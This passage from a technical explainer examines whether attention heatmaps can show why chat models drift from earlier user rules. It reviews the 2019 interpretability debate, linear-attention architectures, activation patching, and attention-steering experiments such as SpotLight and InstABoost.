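| Model's replies, late | 3,000 | 0.450 | 0.00015 |

A token in the restriction now gets almost 17 times as much attention as one in a reply, up from 10 times, because attention per token has fallen by 70% in the replies and by only half in the restriction. The replies are now so much longer that their total share has still tripled, while the restriction's has halved. The totals alone therefore make it look as if the head has shifted away from the restriction.

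The total share of attention a passage receives is the relevant measure of whether other text is crowding out the rule, because it would indicate how much of the head's output comes from that passage if value vectors were equally long. The share per token is better for detecting a preference, such as recency concentration, because it removes the effect of passage length.

An average per token can also mislead, because the last token of a restriction can carry information from the words before it. A head might therefore get the whole rule by attending to that token alone. If it gives that token a weight of 0.06 and the other nine tokens of a ten-token restriction zero, the average is 0.006, which understates the attention to the useful token by a factor of ten.

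### What happens before and after the weights

A head's output still has to pass through feed-forward layers and later heads before it affects the answer. Suppose a head in layer 10 carries "no brand names" to the final token. Later parts of the model must then use this information to lower the probabilities of brand names. If that step fails, or if a signal in favour of naming a phone outweighs it, the model breaks the rule even though it attended to the rule properly. The heatmap could be identical to one from a conversation in which the model complied.

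Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, account for later steps by multiplying each attention weight by a gradient, which measures how much the score of a chosen output would change if that weight rose slightly. The gradient reflects the value vector and everything the model does with it afterwards, but only for small changes in the weight.

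Their formula then sets all negative gradients to zero, to focus on whatever promotes the output. This would be a serious problem for studying a restriction like the rule about brands, which works by making brand names less likely. A map for a brand name would omit any attention that helped to suppress the name, so the restriction would look irrelevant when it was working. A map meant to show the effect of a restriction would have to keep the negative values.

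Heatmaps also don't explain why a head attended where it did. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that tools for this are lacking, and several recent papers try to provide them. Lee and colleagues split the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts. The score is high when a query and a key match in one of these parts. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* looks for small sets of directions that earlier components write into hidden states and that cause a later head to attend to a token. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) add the causes of a head's attention to attribution graphs, which diagram the steps that led to a model's output.

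Some of this work relies on features, directions in a hidden state that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers find them by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe each hidden state using only a few features at a time. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) shows how to split a head's logit into pairs of features:

$$s=\sum_i\sum_j z_i\,z_j\,s_{i,j}+\text{bias terms}$$

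Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature *i* at the attending token, $z_j$ is the strength of feature *j* at the token it attends to, and $s_{i,j}$ measures how well the two match in this head. Suppose "about to recommend a product" has a strength of 2 at the start of the phone answer, "forbidden names" has a strength of 1.5 at the restriction, and $s_{i,j}$ is 1. The pair adds 3 to the logit, which multiplies the restriction's weight relative to other tokens by about 20.

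A decomposition like this could distinguish causes that look the same on a heatmap. The restriction might have a low weight because the model never represented it as a ban on names, because the phone question didn't activate the feature that matches such bans, or because other tokens had higher logits. Since the restriction's hidden states stay fixed, a fall in attention to it between turn 2 and turn 20 must come from the new query, the greater distance or the competing text.

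### Layers without a map

The attention weights of closed models are normally unavailable, and most layers in many current open models don't compute attention weights over the whole conversation.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2026, has 93 layers. Sebastian Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, reports that 69 of them use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. These layers don't compare the current token with each earlier one. They keep a memory matrix of fixed size and update it at every token. In simplified notation, the update that *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes is

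$$M_i=M_{i-1}D_i+\beta_i\left(v_i-M_{i-1}D_i\,k_i\right)k_i^{\top}$$

The matrix $D_i$ makes the old memory decay at a different rate for each dimension of the keys. The term in parentheses is the difference between the new token's value and what the decayed memory would return for its key. The layer stores this difference, multiplied by a strength $\beta_i$. The layer has no softmax and no set of weights that sum to 1. A researcher could calculate how much an earlier token's value still contributes to the output, but the coefficients can be negative, so they can't be read as shares of a total.

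In such a layer, an old instruction can fade much more literally than in ordinary attention. If a dimension keeps 99.9% of its content at each token, about 2% is left after 4,000 tokens, compared with about 67% if it keeps 99.99%. New tokens can also overwrite what remains. A heatmap of the other layers would not show the fading or the overwriting.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's remaining 24 layers do compute attention weights, but only for up to 2,048 earlier tokens, which a separate component selects for each query. In the phone conversation, this component would exclude about half of the text. If it excluded the restriction, the restriction's weight would be exactly zero in that layer. The selection step would cause that zero, and it doesn't appear on the map either.

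Other recent models combine layers in different ways. The Qwen3.5 figures below come from *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), and the rest come from Raschka's notes and his *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

| Model | Layers that can attend to the whole text | Other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 24 of 93 | 69 linear |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | None without prior selection | 69 linear, 24 limited to 2,048 selected tokens |
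| Qwen3.5, largest version listed | 15 of 60 | 45 linear |
| Marin's base model of November 2026 | 12 of 48 | 36 with a sliding window of 2,048 tokens |

There are exceptions. The gallery also lists a 33-billion-parameter coding model from October 2026 with ordinary attention in all 52 layers.

Sliding-window layers give no weight to a restriction 4,000 tokens back, so averaging them with the other layers makes the restriction look neglected in every long conversation, even if the model follows it. In Marin's model, the restriction's average share of attention could not exceed 25%, even if the 12 layers without a sliding window attended to nothing else.

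The full-attention layers in Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 also have output gates. A gate multiplies each entry of the attention result by a factor that depends on the current token, and factors near zero remove most of the result. A bright cell in one of these layers' heatmaps may therefore mark a token that has little effect, even if that token's value vector is long.

### What a map does show

Attention weights, in layers that compute them, show which tokens each head could draw on directly at a given step. A low weight is more informative than a high one because it limits how much the head can have taken from a token. If the restriction has a weight of 0.0001 and its value vector has a length of 8, its contribution is at most 0.0008, negligible next to the other contributions in the invented head above. A high weight shows only that the head could have used the token, and researchers have argued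 since 2019 about how much more it can reveal.

A heatmap could therefore show that the model did not attend directly to "Do not name any brands" when it wrote the name of a phone. The map would have to cover that exact step and show a weight close to zero in every head separately, and all the model's layers would have to use ordinary attention. Even then, the model could have received the rule through later tokens, or attended to it at an earlier step of the answer.

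## Can attention weights explain what a model did?

Attention weights can suggest where to look for an explanation, but they have been poor at predicting failures and can't establish a cause without an experiment. Researchers have argued about this since 2019, partly because they expect different things from an explanation. A faithful explanation identifies what produced the output, while a plausible one convinces people. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) points out that an explanation can have one quality without the other. In the phone conversation, "the model attended to the latest turn and overlooked the rule" is a plausible account of why it named a brand, but it is faithful only if the model named the brand because it attended less to the rule.

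### The case against

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied small models for tasks such as judging whether a movie review is positive or recognising diabetes from a hospital discharge summary. Most of these models used a recurrent network that processes the text word by word in both directions, so the hidden state at each word can reflect the whole text. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and the model bases its prediction on that average.

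If the weights explain the prediction, the words with the highest weights should also be the most important by other measures. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word, and with the effect of deleting each word. On movie reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the two put roughly two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. The correlation with the effect of deletion was about 0.30. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, both correlations were close to 0.1.

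Agreement was much better in a simpler model that processed each word separately before averaging (the correlation with gradients was 0.65 on movie reviews). Jain and Wallace therefore suspect that the recurrent network causes the weaker agreement. It mixes information from many words into each hidden state, but a heatmap displays the weight on that state as the weight on a single word. They concede that neither gradients nor deletion measures a word's true importance, and that the many irrelevant words in a text may lower the correlations. But irrelevant words should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and deletion, which was generally higher by more than 0.2.

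Jain and Wallace then changed the weights but not the hidden states. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original map highlights "waste" and the alternative highlights "was", yet the model's score was 0.01 with both. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so presenting either map as the explanation would be misleading. For patients the model classified as diabetic, however, moving attention away from the original words did change the prediction, probably because a few telling words decided those cases.

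Different attention maps can give the same result. Suppose a model takes a weighted average of three words' scores, which are 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give an average of 2, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0, although the two maps highlight entirely different words. If a recurrent network has made all three scores nearly equal, almost any weights will give about the same average.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed highly attended items instead of moving attention elsewhere. In their main models, the last attention layer weighs whole sentences, usually ten or fewer. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted category changed. They did the same with a randomly chosen sentence. In 84% to 90% of texts across four datasets, neither removal changed the category. In another 8% to 12%, only removing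 the top sentence changed it. The weights were therefore informative, but the models usually predicted the same category without the top sentence.

A model may have used a sentence even if removing it doesn't change the output. Serrano and Smith note that a question about sports may reveal its topic in several sentences, any one of which is enough. Their next experiment partly addresses this by removing items in ranked order, from the top down, until the category changes. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, ranking by gradients needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as ranking by attention did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance, a milder verdict than the title *Attention is not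 Explanation*.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but had two objections to the experiments in which Jain and Wallace changed the weights.

- **An explanation need not be the only one.** A model that reduces a review of 179 words to a single score can reach that score in many ways. The existence of another set of weights doesn't show that the model's own weights are meaningless.
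- **The changed weights didn't come from a model.** Training adjusts the attention layer together with everything else. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. In the simplest, they trained a model whose attention weights were always equal. This barely reduced performance on the two news datasets, so they dropped those datasets, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. The attention maps were fairly stable for short movie-review sentences but differed considerably between runs for patients without diabetes, which makes it less surprising that Jain and Wallace could find alternative maps for those patients.

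To meet their own objection, they trained a complete second model, which they call an adversary, to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. Training minimised

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where TVD is the distance between the two models' predictions, KL measures how much their attention weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets how much a difference in attention counts.

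Finally, they tested whether attention weights are useful to another model. They took a simple network that processes each word in isolation and set its word weights to those of the original model or the adversary. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy between 0 and 1, for the adversary they used in this test ($\lambda$ = 0.001).

| Dataset | Original model | Equal weights | Adversary | Simple network with original's weights | Simple network with adversary's weights |
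|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Short review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia type | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.932 |

The adversarial model's results support Jain and Wallace's main point. On movie reviews, it was as accurate as the original model, although their attention maps differed by 0.615 on a scale with a maximum of 0.693. The objection about freely chosen weights doesn't apply because the adversarial model was trained. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this result should worry anyone looking for the one faithful interpretation of a model in its attention weights.

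But the simple network usually performed poorly with the adversary's weights. On movie reviews it scored lower with them than with equal weights, which gave 0.863. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that through ordinary training, attention learns something meaningful about which words matter. The diabetes result is weaker evidence for this, because that adversary was itself a worse classifier. More generally, the test shows that the highlighted words are useful for the task, but the original model may still have relied on other words.

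Later work suggested that low weights can be misleading too. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a way to train models to give certain words little weight while still relying on them, presumably through the hidden states of other words.

Attention maps may not even do well as plausible explanations. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) asked whether maps increase people's trust in a model and reliance on it. They considered only tasks where attention agrees well with measures of importance, and still concluded that attention can't serve as an explanation. But trust is a questionable standard, since a faithful explanation of a bad decision ought to reduce trust.

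### From small classifiers to chat models

The 2019 experiments mostly tested recurrent classifiers with one attention layer, and Serrano and Smith warn that other kinds of attention may behave differently. The results may also not carry over from one task to another. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports a 2022 argument that how useful attention is as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

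The problem of mixed hidden states carries over to chat models and is probably worse there. Attention matched other measures of importance best when each hidden state held information about a single word, but after dozens of layers, each one combines information from many words.

The possibility that different attention maps give the same result applies in part to transformers. Suppose a head's value vectors have 128 entries and it attends to 4,000 tokens. Its output stays exactly the same as long as the 4,000 weights satisfy 129 equations, one for each entry of the output and one for the sum of the weights. Infinitely many sets of weights do so. But the weights can't vary freely, because once the keys are fixed, the 128 entries of the query determine all 4,000 weights. Keeping the output the same puts 128 conditions on those 128 numbers, which usually leaves few alternatives or none. This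 is Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applied to a transformer. A differently trained model would have different keys, though, so the calculation doesn't rule out an adversarial model like theirs.

The finding that models can do without attention applies least to ordinary transformers. In the 2019 classifiers, the recurrent network had already moved information between words before the attention layer. In an ordinary transformer, only attention moves information between tokens, so a model without it could not take account of the instruction "Do not name any brands". But Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe an experiment in which researchers removed each of BERT's 144 attention heads in turn and found that most individual heads contributed very little.

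Outcomes are also harder to define for a chat model. Serrano and Smith could check whether a classifier's chosen category changed, but they point out that almost any intervention might change the next word of a generated text. Studies of whether a model follows a restriction can avoid this problem by checking, for example, whether an answer names a brand.

The most important lesson from 2019 is that an attention map can change without the output changing, so in the phone conversation, attention to the rule could fall between turn 2 and turn 20 without affecting the answer. A map may still be useful, depending on whether people want to use it to suggest a hypothesis, predict a failure or establish the failure's cause.

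### Suggesting a hypothesis

The best-supported use of attention maps is to generate hypotheses. Kadem and Zheng recommend this use and reserve causal claims for experiments that intervene in the model. A hypothesis from a map only needs to be more promising than a random guess, and Serrano and Smith's comparison with random sentences suggests that highly attended items meet this standard.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) go further in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, calling attention a "mechanistic blueprint" of a model's reasoning. (They are not the Li and colleagues who studied instruction drift.) They recorded attention while Qwen3-4B-Base solved school mathematics problems, and sorted the heads by how far back they attend on average. In the heads that attend furthest back, a few tokens received attention from many later ones. These "anchor" tokens were often definitions, intermediate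 results or decisions. Just before an anchor, or at the same token, heads that normally attend to nearby text tended to attend further back. Li, Dong and colleagues interpret this as the model planning a step and then fixing it in place.

One experiment went beyond attention maps by replacing a token in 70 problems with another that the model considered likely at that position, then letting the model continue. The new solution shared fewer words with the original when the replaced token was an anchor, meaning one that got a lot of later attention. The average overlap was 0.534 for anchors and 0.631 for tokens that got little later attention, and it was lower for anchors in 87% of trials.

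The other test used attention to guide training. In reinforcement learning, every token of a correct solution normally gets equal credit. Li, Dong and colleagues gave 50% more credit to the 40% of tokens that received the most attention from later tokens. On a number puzzle, accuracy after training was 60.4%, compared with 52.6% with equal credit and 55.0% when random tokens got the extra credit. Accuracy reached 63.1% when the method combined these anchor tokens with the tokens that prepare them. On mathematics problems, giving the extra credit to the lowest-ranked tokens brought no improvement.

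These results are good evidence that attention weights can help identify tokens that matter. They are weaker evidence that those tokens matter because the model attends to them, since replacing a token changes the text without showing how the token's influence spreads. The alternatives to an anchor such as an intermediate result may also differ more in meaning than the alternatives to an ordinary connecting word. A researcher could reasonably use this method to decide which tokens of a long conversation to examine first.

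### Predicting a failure

An attention heatmap could be a useful warning sign even if the attention pattern doesn't cause the failure. But it would have to look different when the model fails than when it succeeds, and testing that requires heatmaps from both failed and successful conversations.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) is a clear example, and it tests a restriction much like the rule about brands. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to complete 2,500 prompts, such as "The capital of France is", with one word other than the obvious one. The model's preferred answer broke the rule in 624 cases. The first version of the paper reported that in 87.5% of failures, the model attended more to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the words "do not". It concluded that naming the word had prompted the model to say it.

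Rana later corrected several errors, reran the experiments and checked the successes as well. The attention pattern appeared in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes. By these figures, a prompt that shows the pattern has a 24% chance of failure, slightly below the 25% for all prompts, so the pattern is useless as a warning.

Comparing the forbidden word's probability with and without the instruction predicted failures better than attention did. The instruction raised this probability in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes, and a prompt where this happened had about a 41% chance of failure. Part of this difference is automatic, because a higher probability for the forbidden word makes failure more likely. Rana still recommends monitoring probabilities instead of attention.

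*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) used three models that answer questions about images to test the common assumption that an answer is more trustworthy when attention is concentrated on one part of the image. Across 3,090 questions, the correlation between correctness and two measures of concentration was practically zero (0.001 and −0.012). In one example, PaliGemma's attention was sharply focused on a dog, but the model wrongly answered that the dog wasn't wearing a collar. Attention was often scattered when the models correctly answered questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was raining.

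Mann and colleagues extracted more information from the same weights by training a neural network on the attention maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 to predict whether the model's answers were correct. On questions about whether an object is in an image, the network reached an AUROC of 0.725. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact from hidden states, reached 0.956 at the best layer.

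Hidden-state scores vary by model and depend heavily on the probe, so the gap is not a general measure of how much better hidden states are. The best hidden-state probe for PaliGemma reached only 0.738. For LLaVA-1.5, a linear probe on the final hidden state scored 0.620, less than the network trained on attention. Still, the results suggest that attention contains some information about errors, and that a person looking at a heatmap would probably miss it.

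Neither study covers a rule that a user sets many turns before the answer. Rana's instruction and question are in the same message, and Mann and colleagues predict factual errors about images. To test whether attention can warn of a broken rule like the one in the phone conversation, researchers would need maps of many long conversations, including those where the model followed the rule. They should also compare the maps with simpler predictors, such as the number of turns since the rule or the probability of a brand name.

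### Establishing a cause

Attention can be necessary for an answer even if attention maps don't predict whether the answer is correct. Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of each image that got the most attention, and accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is causally necessary, but the experiment shows only that the models needed the masked parts of the image. The drops are relative to the complete image, so they don't show how much worse it is to mask the most attended parts than an equally large area elsewhere.

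Rana used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another to see whether the output changes. Rana ran the same prompt with and without the instruction. In the run with the instruction, Rana replaced the hidden state after a given layer, at the position just before the answer, with the corresponding state from the other run. This should remove any effect of the instruction held in that state.

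When the model had obeyed the instruction, replacing the state after layer 25 with one from a run without the instruction raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07. The rise was 0.24 after layer 26 and 0.38 after the final layer (27, counting from 0). The last hidden state alone determines the next word, so 0.38 is the instruction's whole effect. When the state was replaced after layer 25, the last two layers restored most of that effect. Only attention could have brought in the necessary information from other positions, so attention in those layers apparently helped the model to obey.

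Replacing the attention output of one layer changed the probability by no more than 0.10. This fits the idea that several layers can bring in the instruction, so the others partly make up for the loss of one. Rana's attention measures, which averaged over layers, did not show this. They were similar whether or not the model obeyed, even though attention was probably carrying the instruction's effect.

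When the model failed to follow the instruction, restoring the state from the run without the instruction lowered the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.15. For these prompts, the instruction had made the forbidden word more likely on average. If a similar effect occurred in the phone conversation, more attention to "Do not name any brands" might not help, and could even make a brand name more likely. Rana's patching doesn't show which tokens the attention had to reach. Rana notes that this would take knockout experiments, which block attention between chosen tokens.

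## What happens when attention to the earlier instruction is cut or raised?

Cutting off attention to an instruction can make a model stop following it. Raising attention to the instruction often makes the model follow it better, including in conversations of five to eight turns. These experiments are the best evidence that attention affects whether a model follows instructions, but they don't show that a natural decline in attention caused a particular lapse.

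### Cutting attention to the goal

In *When Attention Closes*, Dongre, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a goal, such as a persona or a list of facts to remember, can influence a later answer. The model can attend to the tokens that state the goal, or it can use information about the goal already stored in later hidden states. Their Goal Accessibility Ratio measures attention from the tokens a model generates to the tokens that define its goal. In the phone conversation, this would be the attention from the words of the answer to "Do not name any brands".

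The researchers then cut off this attention with a sliding window, which lets them predict the turn at which the goal falls outside the window. With a window of 1,000 tokens and turns of 200 tokens, for example, a goal stated at the start falls outside it after about five turns.

In the open model Mistral, recall of 20 facts fell from near-perfect to 11%, or about two facts. Although users applied no adversarial pressure, the model also broke its persona more often than in a comparison where they did. Both effects began at the predicted turn, which makes it unlikely that some other feature of long conversations caused them. Later tokens could still have carried information from earlier text, but this evidently preserved few of the facts.

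Some other models kept following the goal when attention to it had almost vanished. Others failed even though a probe could still read information about the goal from their hidden states. The layer at which this information became readable ranged from 2 to 27. In the four main models, probes on the hidden states predicted, with an AUROC of up to 0.99, whether a model would recall the facts in a given conversation. Probes on the input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, did no better than chance.

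One model can therefore succeed and another fail with the same low attention to the instruction. Dongre and colleagues report that the gap between the loss of attention and what probes can still read predicts which models will keep following the goal. A heatmap shows the loss of attention but not what probes can still read.

The Mistral result is strong evidence that some models need direct attention to an earlier instruction. However, cutting attention to zero is much more drastic than the declines people point to in heatmaps. A sliding window also hides the model's own early replies, which may have helped it stay in character.

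### Measuring what remains of a prompt

Xiang raised attention instead of cutting it, after measuring how quickly a prompt's influence fades. This fading is hard to measure in ordinary conversations because different prompts lead to different replies. If the hidden states differ 500 tokens later, the model may have retained something about the prompt, or it may just be processing different text.

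To separate the two, Xiang put the same human-written text after two different prompts and subtracted the hidden states:

$$\Delta_l(t)=h_l(x'\circ c,\;t)-h_l(x\circ c,\;t)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the prompts, $c$ is the shared text that follows, and $h_l$ is the hidden state after layer *l*, *t* tokens into that text. Since $c$ is the same in both cases, any difference in $h_l$ must come from the prompts. Xiang calls this difference the prompt offset.

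The part of the offset shared by different continuations shrank roughly in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens after the prompt. In the last layer of the trained model Pythia-160m, α was about 0.65, so this part shrank to about 64% of its size each time $t$ doubled. Between 16 and 1,024 tokens after the prompt, about 93% of it disappeared.

Training made the offset fade faster, since the exponent α was only 0.36 in the same layer before training. In the other trained models, which had up to 1.5 billion parameters, the deeper layers mostly had exponents between 0.55 and 0.7. The offset faded at almost the same rate whether the two sentences were unrelated or differed by one word (0.70 and 0.69 in Pythia-160m). A bigger difference between the prompts made the offset larger but didn't make it last longer.

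These measurements used ordinary sentences as prompts, and none of the models had chat training. The offset therefore shows how much of any trace is left, but not whether a model would still obey an instruction.

### Why attention weights misjudged the trace

A head's output is a sum over tokens, so Xiang could split attention's contribution to the offset exactly into a direct part from the prompt's tokens and a relayed part from later tokens.

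In the untrained Pythia-160m, the direct part faded with an exponent of 0.68 in layer 11, but the relayed part hardly faded (0.01). By the end of the text, 97% of the offset was relayed. Looking only at attention to the prompt would have greatly overstated how fast the model was losing the prompt.

After training, the direct part had an exponent of 0.41 and the relayed part 0.23, but their sum had an exponent of 0.63. The sum can shrink faster than either part because the parts point in partly opposite directions. For example, if the direct part shrinks by 60%, from 10 to 4, and the relayed part shrinks by 33%, from −3 to −2, the sum shrinks by 71%, from 7 to 2.

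Attention to the prompt matched the measured fading only briefly, early in training, from around step 512 to step 1,000 of 143,000. Before that, the attention weights didn't capture the relayed part. Afterwards, attention sinks dominated the weights. These sinks, which included the first token and some delimiters within the prompt, carried no information specific to that prompt. Multiplying the weights by the lengths of the value vectors didn't solve the problem.

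### Boosting the prompt, with a placebo

To find out whether dilution was responsible for the fading, Xiang added a bias to the logits of the prompt's tokens:

$$\text{bias}=s\,\log\frac{q+1}{P}$$

where *q* is the position of the attending token, *P* is the length of the prompt and *s* is the strength of the boost. The bias grows with distance to offset the falling share of the prompt. At position 1,000, a boost of strength 1 multiplies the exponentials of a 28-token prompt's logits by about 36, and a boost of strength 0.5 multiplies them by about 6. The boost leaves out the first token, so it doesn't strengthen a sink there, a problem that could affect split-softmax.

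Strength 1 nearly stopped the fading in the untrained model, where α in the last layer fell from 0.35 to 0.06. This is good evidence that dilution causes the fading there, because attention in an untrained model is close to uniform. In the trained model, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25.

Changing attention this much disturbs a model in other ways too, so Xiang compared the boost with a placebo that gave the same boost to an equally long passage right after the prompt. The table shows α in the last layer of the trained Pythia-160m and the increase in perplexity. A lower α means slower fading.

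| Strength | α, prompt boosted | Perplexity | α, placebo | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | +0.7% | 0.64 | +0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | +7.1% | 0.59 | +4.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

With the boost at strength 0.5, about 14% of the offset survives from 16 to 1,024 tokens, compared with 7% for the placebo. So the boost slowed the fading because it went to the prompt, not because any disturbance of attention would. At higher strengths, the placebo had some effect too. Xiang's explanation is that the tokens right after the prompt already carry information about it, so boosting them strengthens relay.

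Boosting attention to the prompt worsened predictions more than the placebo boost did at equal strength, perhaps because the text that followed was unrelated to the prompt. In a smaller preliminary test on continuations generated from the prompt, the two boosts worsened predictions by about the same amount. Boosting an instruction relevant to the conversation might therefore harm predictions less.

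Xiang also tried boosting each head by a different amount, calibrated to keep that head's attention to the prompt from declining. This raised perplexity by at least 140%, and the offset in the first layer grew with distance instead of staying level (α = −0.12). The calibration didn't work properly in the trained model, which Xiang interprets as another sign that the attention a head gives the prompt differs from the information it takes from it.

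Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the fading. The experiment doesn't fully support this for trained models, because a bias that grows with distance would offset any loss of attention that grows with distance, whether from dilution or from recency concentration.

### Keeping a model in French

Xiang also tested the boost on chat models with the system prompt "answer only in French". In single replies of 2,048 tokens, a boost of strength 0.5 raised the share of replies entirely in French from 31% to 94% in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. In the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost.

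With attention to the instruction raised, the model often started writing about the instruction itself. In the 1.5B model, the share of replies whose second half discussed the instruction rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Xiang forced all replies to the same length, and much of this discussion was filler after the story had ended, so the problem may be smaller in normal use.

In the eight-turn test with the 1.5B model, Xiang let replies end naturally. In every turn, the user asked in English for the next chapter of a story. Xiang tested the growing boost at two strengths and, for each, a constant boost with the same average bias. Each row of the table covers 32 conversations.

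| Boost | Conversations entirely in French | French in the last three turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 81–87% (range after the first turn) |
| Growing, strength 0.1 | 84% | 90% |
| Constant, same average | 84% | 94% |
| Growing, strength 0.25 | 91% | 96% |
| Constant, same average | 88% | 94% |

The improvement from 78% to 91% is a difference of four conversations, 29 instead of 25. If the boost did nothing, a gap at least that large in either direction would still occur about 30% of the time, so Xiang describes the results as trends. The side effects were smaller than in the single-reply test. Replies were about 10% shorter, and the model wrote about the instruction more than usual in the first reply but not in late turns.

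The constant boost did about as well as the growing one. If the main problem were that attention to the instruction fades, the growing boost should have done better in later turns. Xiang concludes that the benefit comes from extra attention to the instruction in general. Still, 32 conversations are too few to rule out a modest advantage for the growing boost.

French is also an unusually easy rule to maintain, because each French reply makes another more likely. In a separate test, Xiang let models write freely and trained a simple classifier to identify which of two prompts had produced a text from only a short window of its words. After 512 tokens, the classifier identified the prompt's language 81% of the time for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, but it could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. The French results may therefore not apply to the rule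 about brands, which earlier replies do little to maintain.

### Attention steering on other rules

Methods that change attention while a model is running, without retraining it, are known as attention steering. Split-softmax is an early example. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, introduced a method called SpotLight, which sets a target for the instruction's share of attention and intervenes only when a head falls below it. If the current share is $\psi$ and the target is $\psi^*$, SpotLight adds $\log(\psi^*/\psi)$ to the logits of the instruction's tokens, which gives a new share of

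$$\psi_{\text{new}}=\frac{\psi^*}{1+\psi^*-\psi}$$

With the target of 10% that they used, a share of 1% becomes 9.2%. The method applies to every head in every layer.

Their multi-turn test is one of the closest to the brand example. Each of 300 conversations begins with five rules and continues for five turns, and a program checks every reply. In one conversation, the user bans commas and the words "community" and "funny", among other things. In the fourth turn, the user asks for a blog post in the form of a funny riddle.

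Accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% over the five turns without steering and by 9.3% with it. In Granite 3.1 8B, steering reduced the drop from 22.1% to 6.3%. By the last turn, the steered models scored 25.7% higher on average than the unsteered ones.

Accuracy still declined by 9.3% with SpotLight, even though it raises the rules' share of attention to at least 9.1% in every head that would otherwise fall below the 10% target. Heads that started well above 10% could still have lost attention to the rules, and 10% may not have been enough. But the decline might also have a cause that extra attention only partly offsets.

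Venkateswaran and Contractor also tried repeating the rules in every turn. This cut the unsteered models' drop from about 20% to around 5% without changing how the models compute attention. SpotLight without repetition still had higher accuracy overall, and combining the two helped further.

Steering also helped on single messages, where there were no earlier turns to forget. Each message contained a task and one to three rules, and Llama 3.1 8B followed all the rules 51% of the time with SpotLight and 42% without. All seven models improved, including one with 72 billion parameters.

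In Llama 3.1 8B, steering only one layer, whether a single head or all of them, often made compliance worse than no steering. Steering one head in every layer helped, and steering all heads in all layers helped most. This fits Rana's finding that no single layer's attention accounted for most of an instruction's effect. So if boosting one head fails to improve compliance, that is weak evidence that attention doesn't matter.

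SpotLight raised the average response time on the single-message test from 3.70 to 4.91 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 4.96 to 5.27 seconds for Granite 3.1 8B. It also uses more memory because it prevents some caching optimizations. If the target is far too high, the output becomes incoherent.

A simpler method, InstABoost, adds the same constant to the logits of all instruction tokens in every head. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues compared it with SpotLight and PASTA in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025). PASTA is an older method that selects certain heads and, in those heads, weakens attention to everything except the instruction. The researchers used Llama 3 8B Instruct and put the instruction directly before the user's question. The table shows how often answers adopted the requested persona or emotion.

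| Method | Persona | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction without a boost | 86.0% | 69.3% |
| PASTA | 88.5% | 82.3% |
| SpotLight | 79.0% | 92.7% |
| InstABoost | 92.5% | 88.0% |

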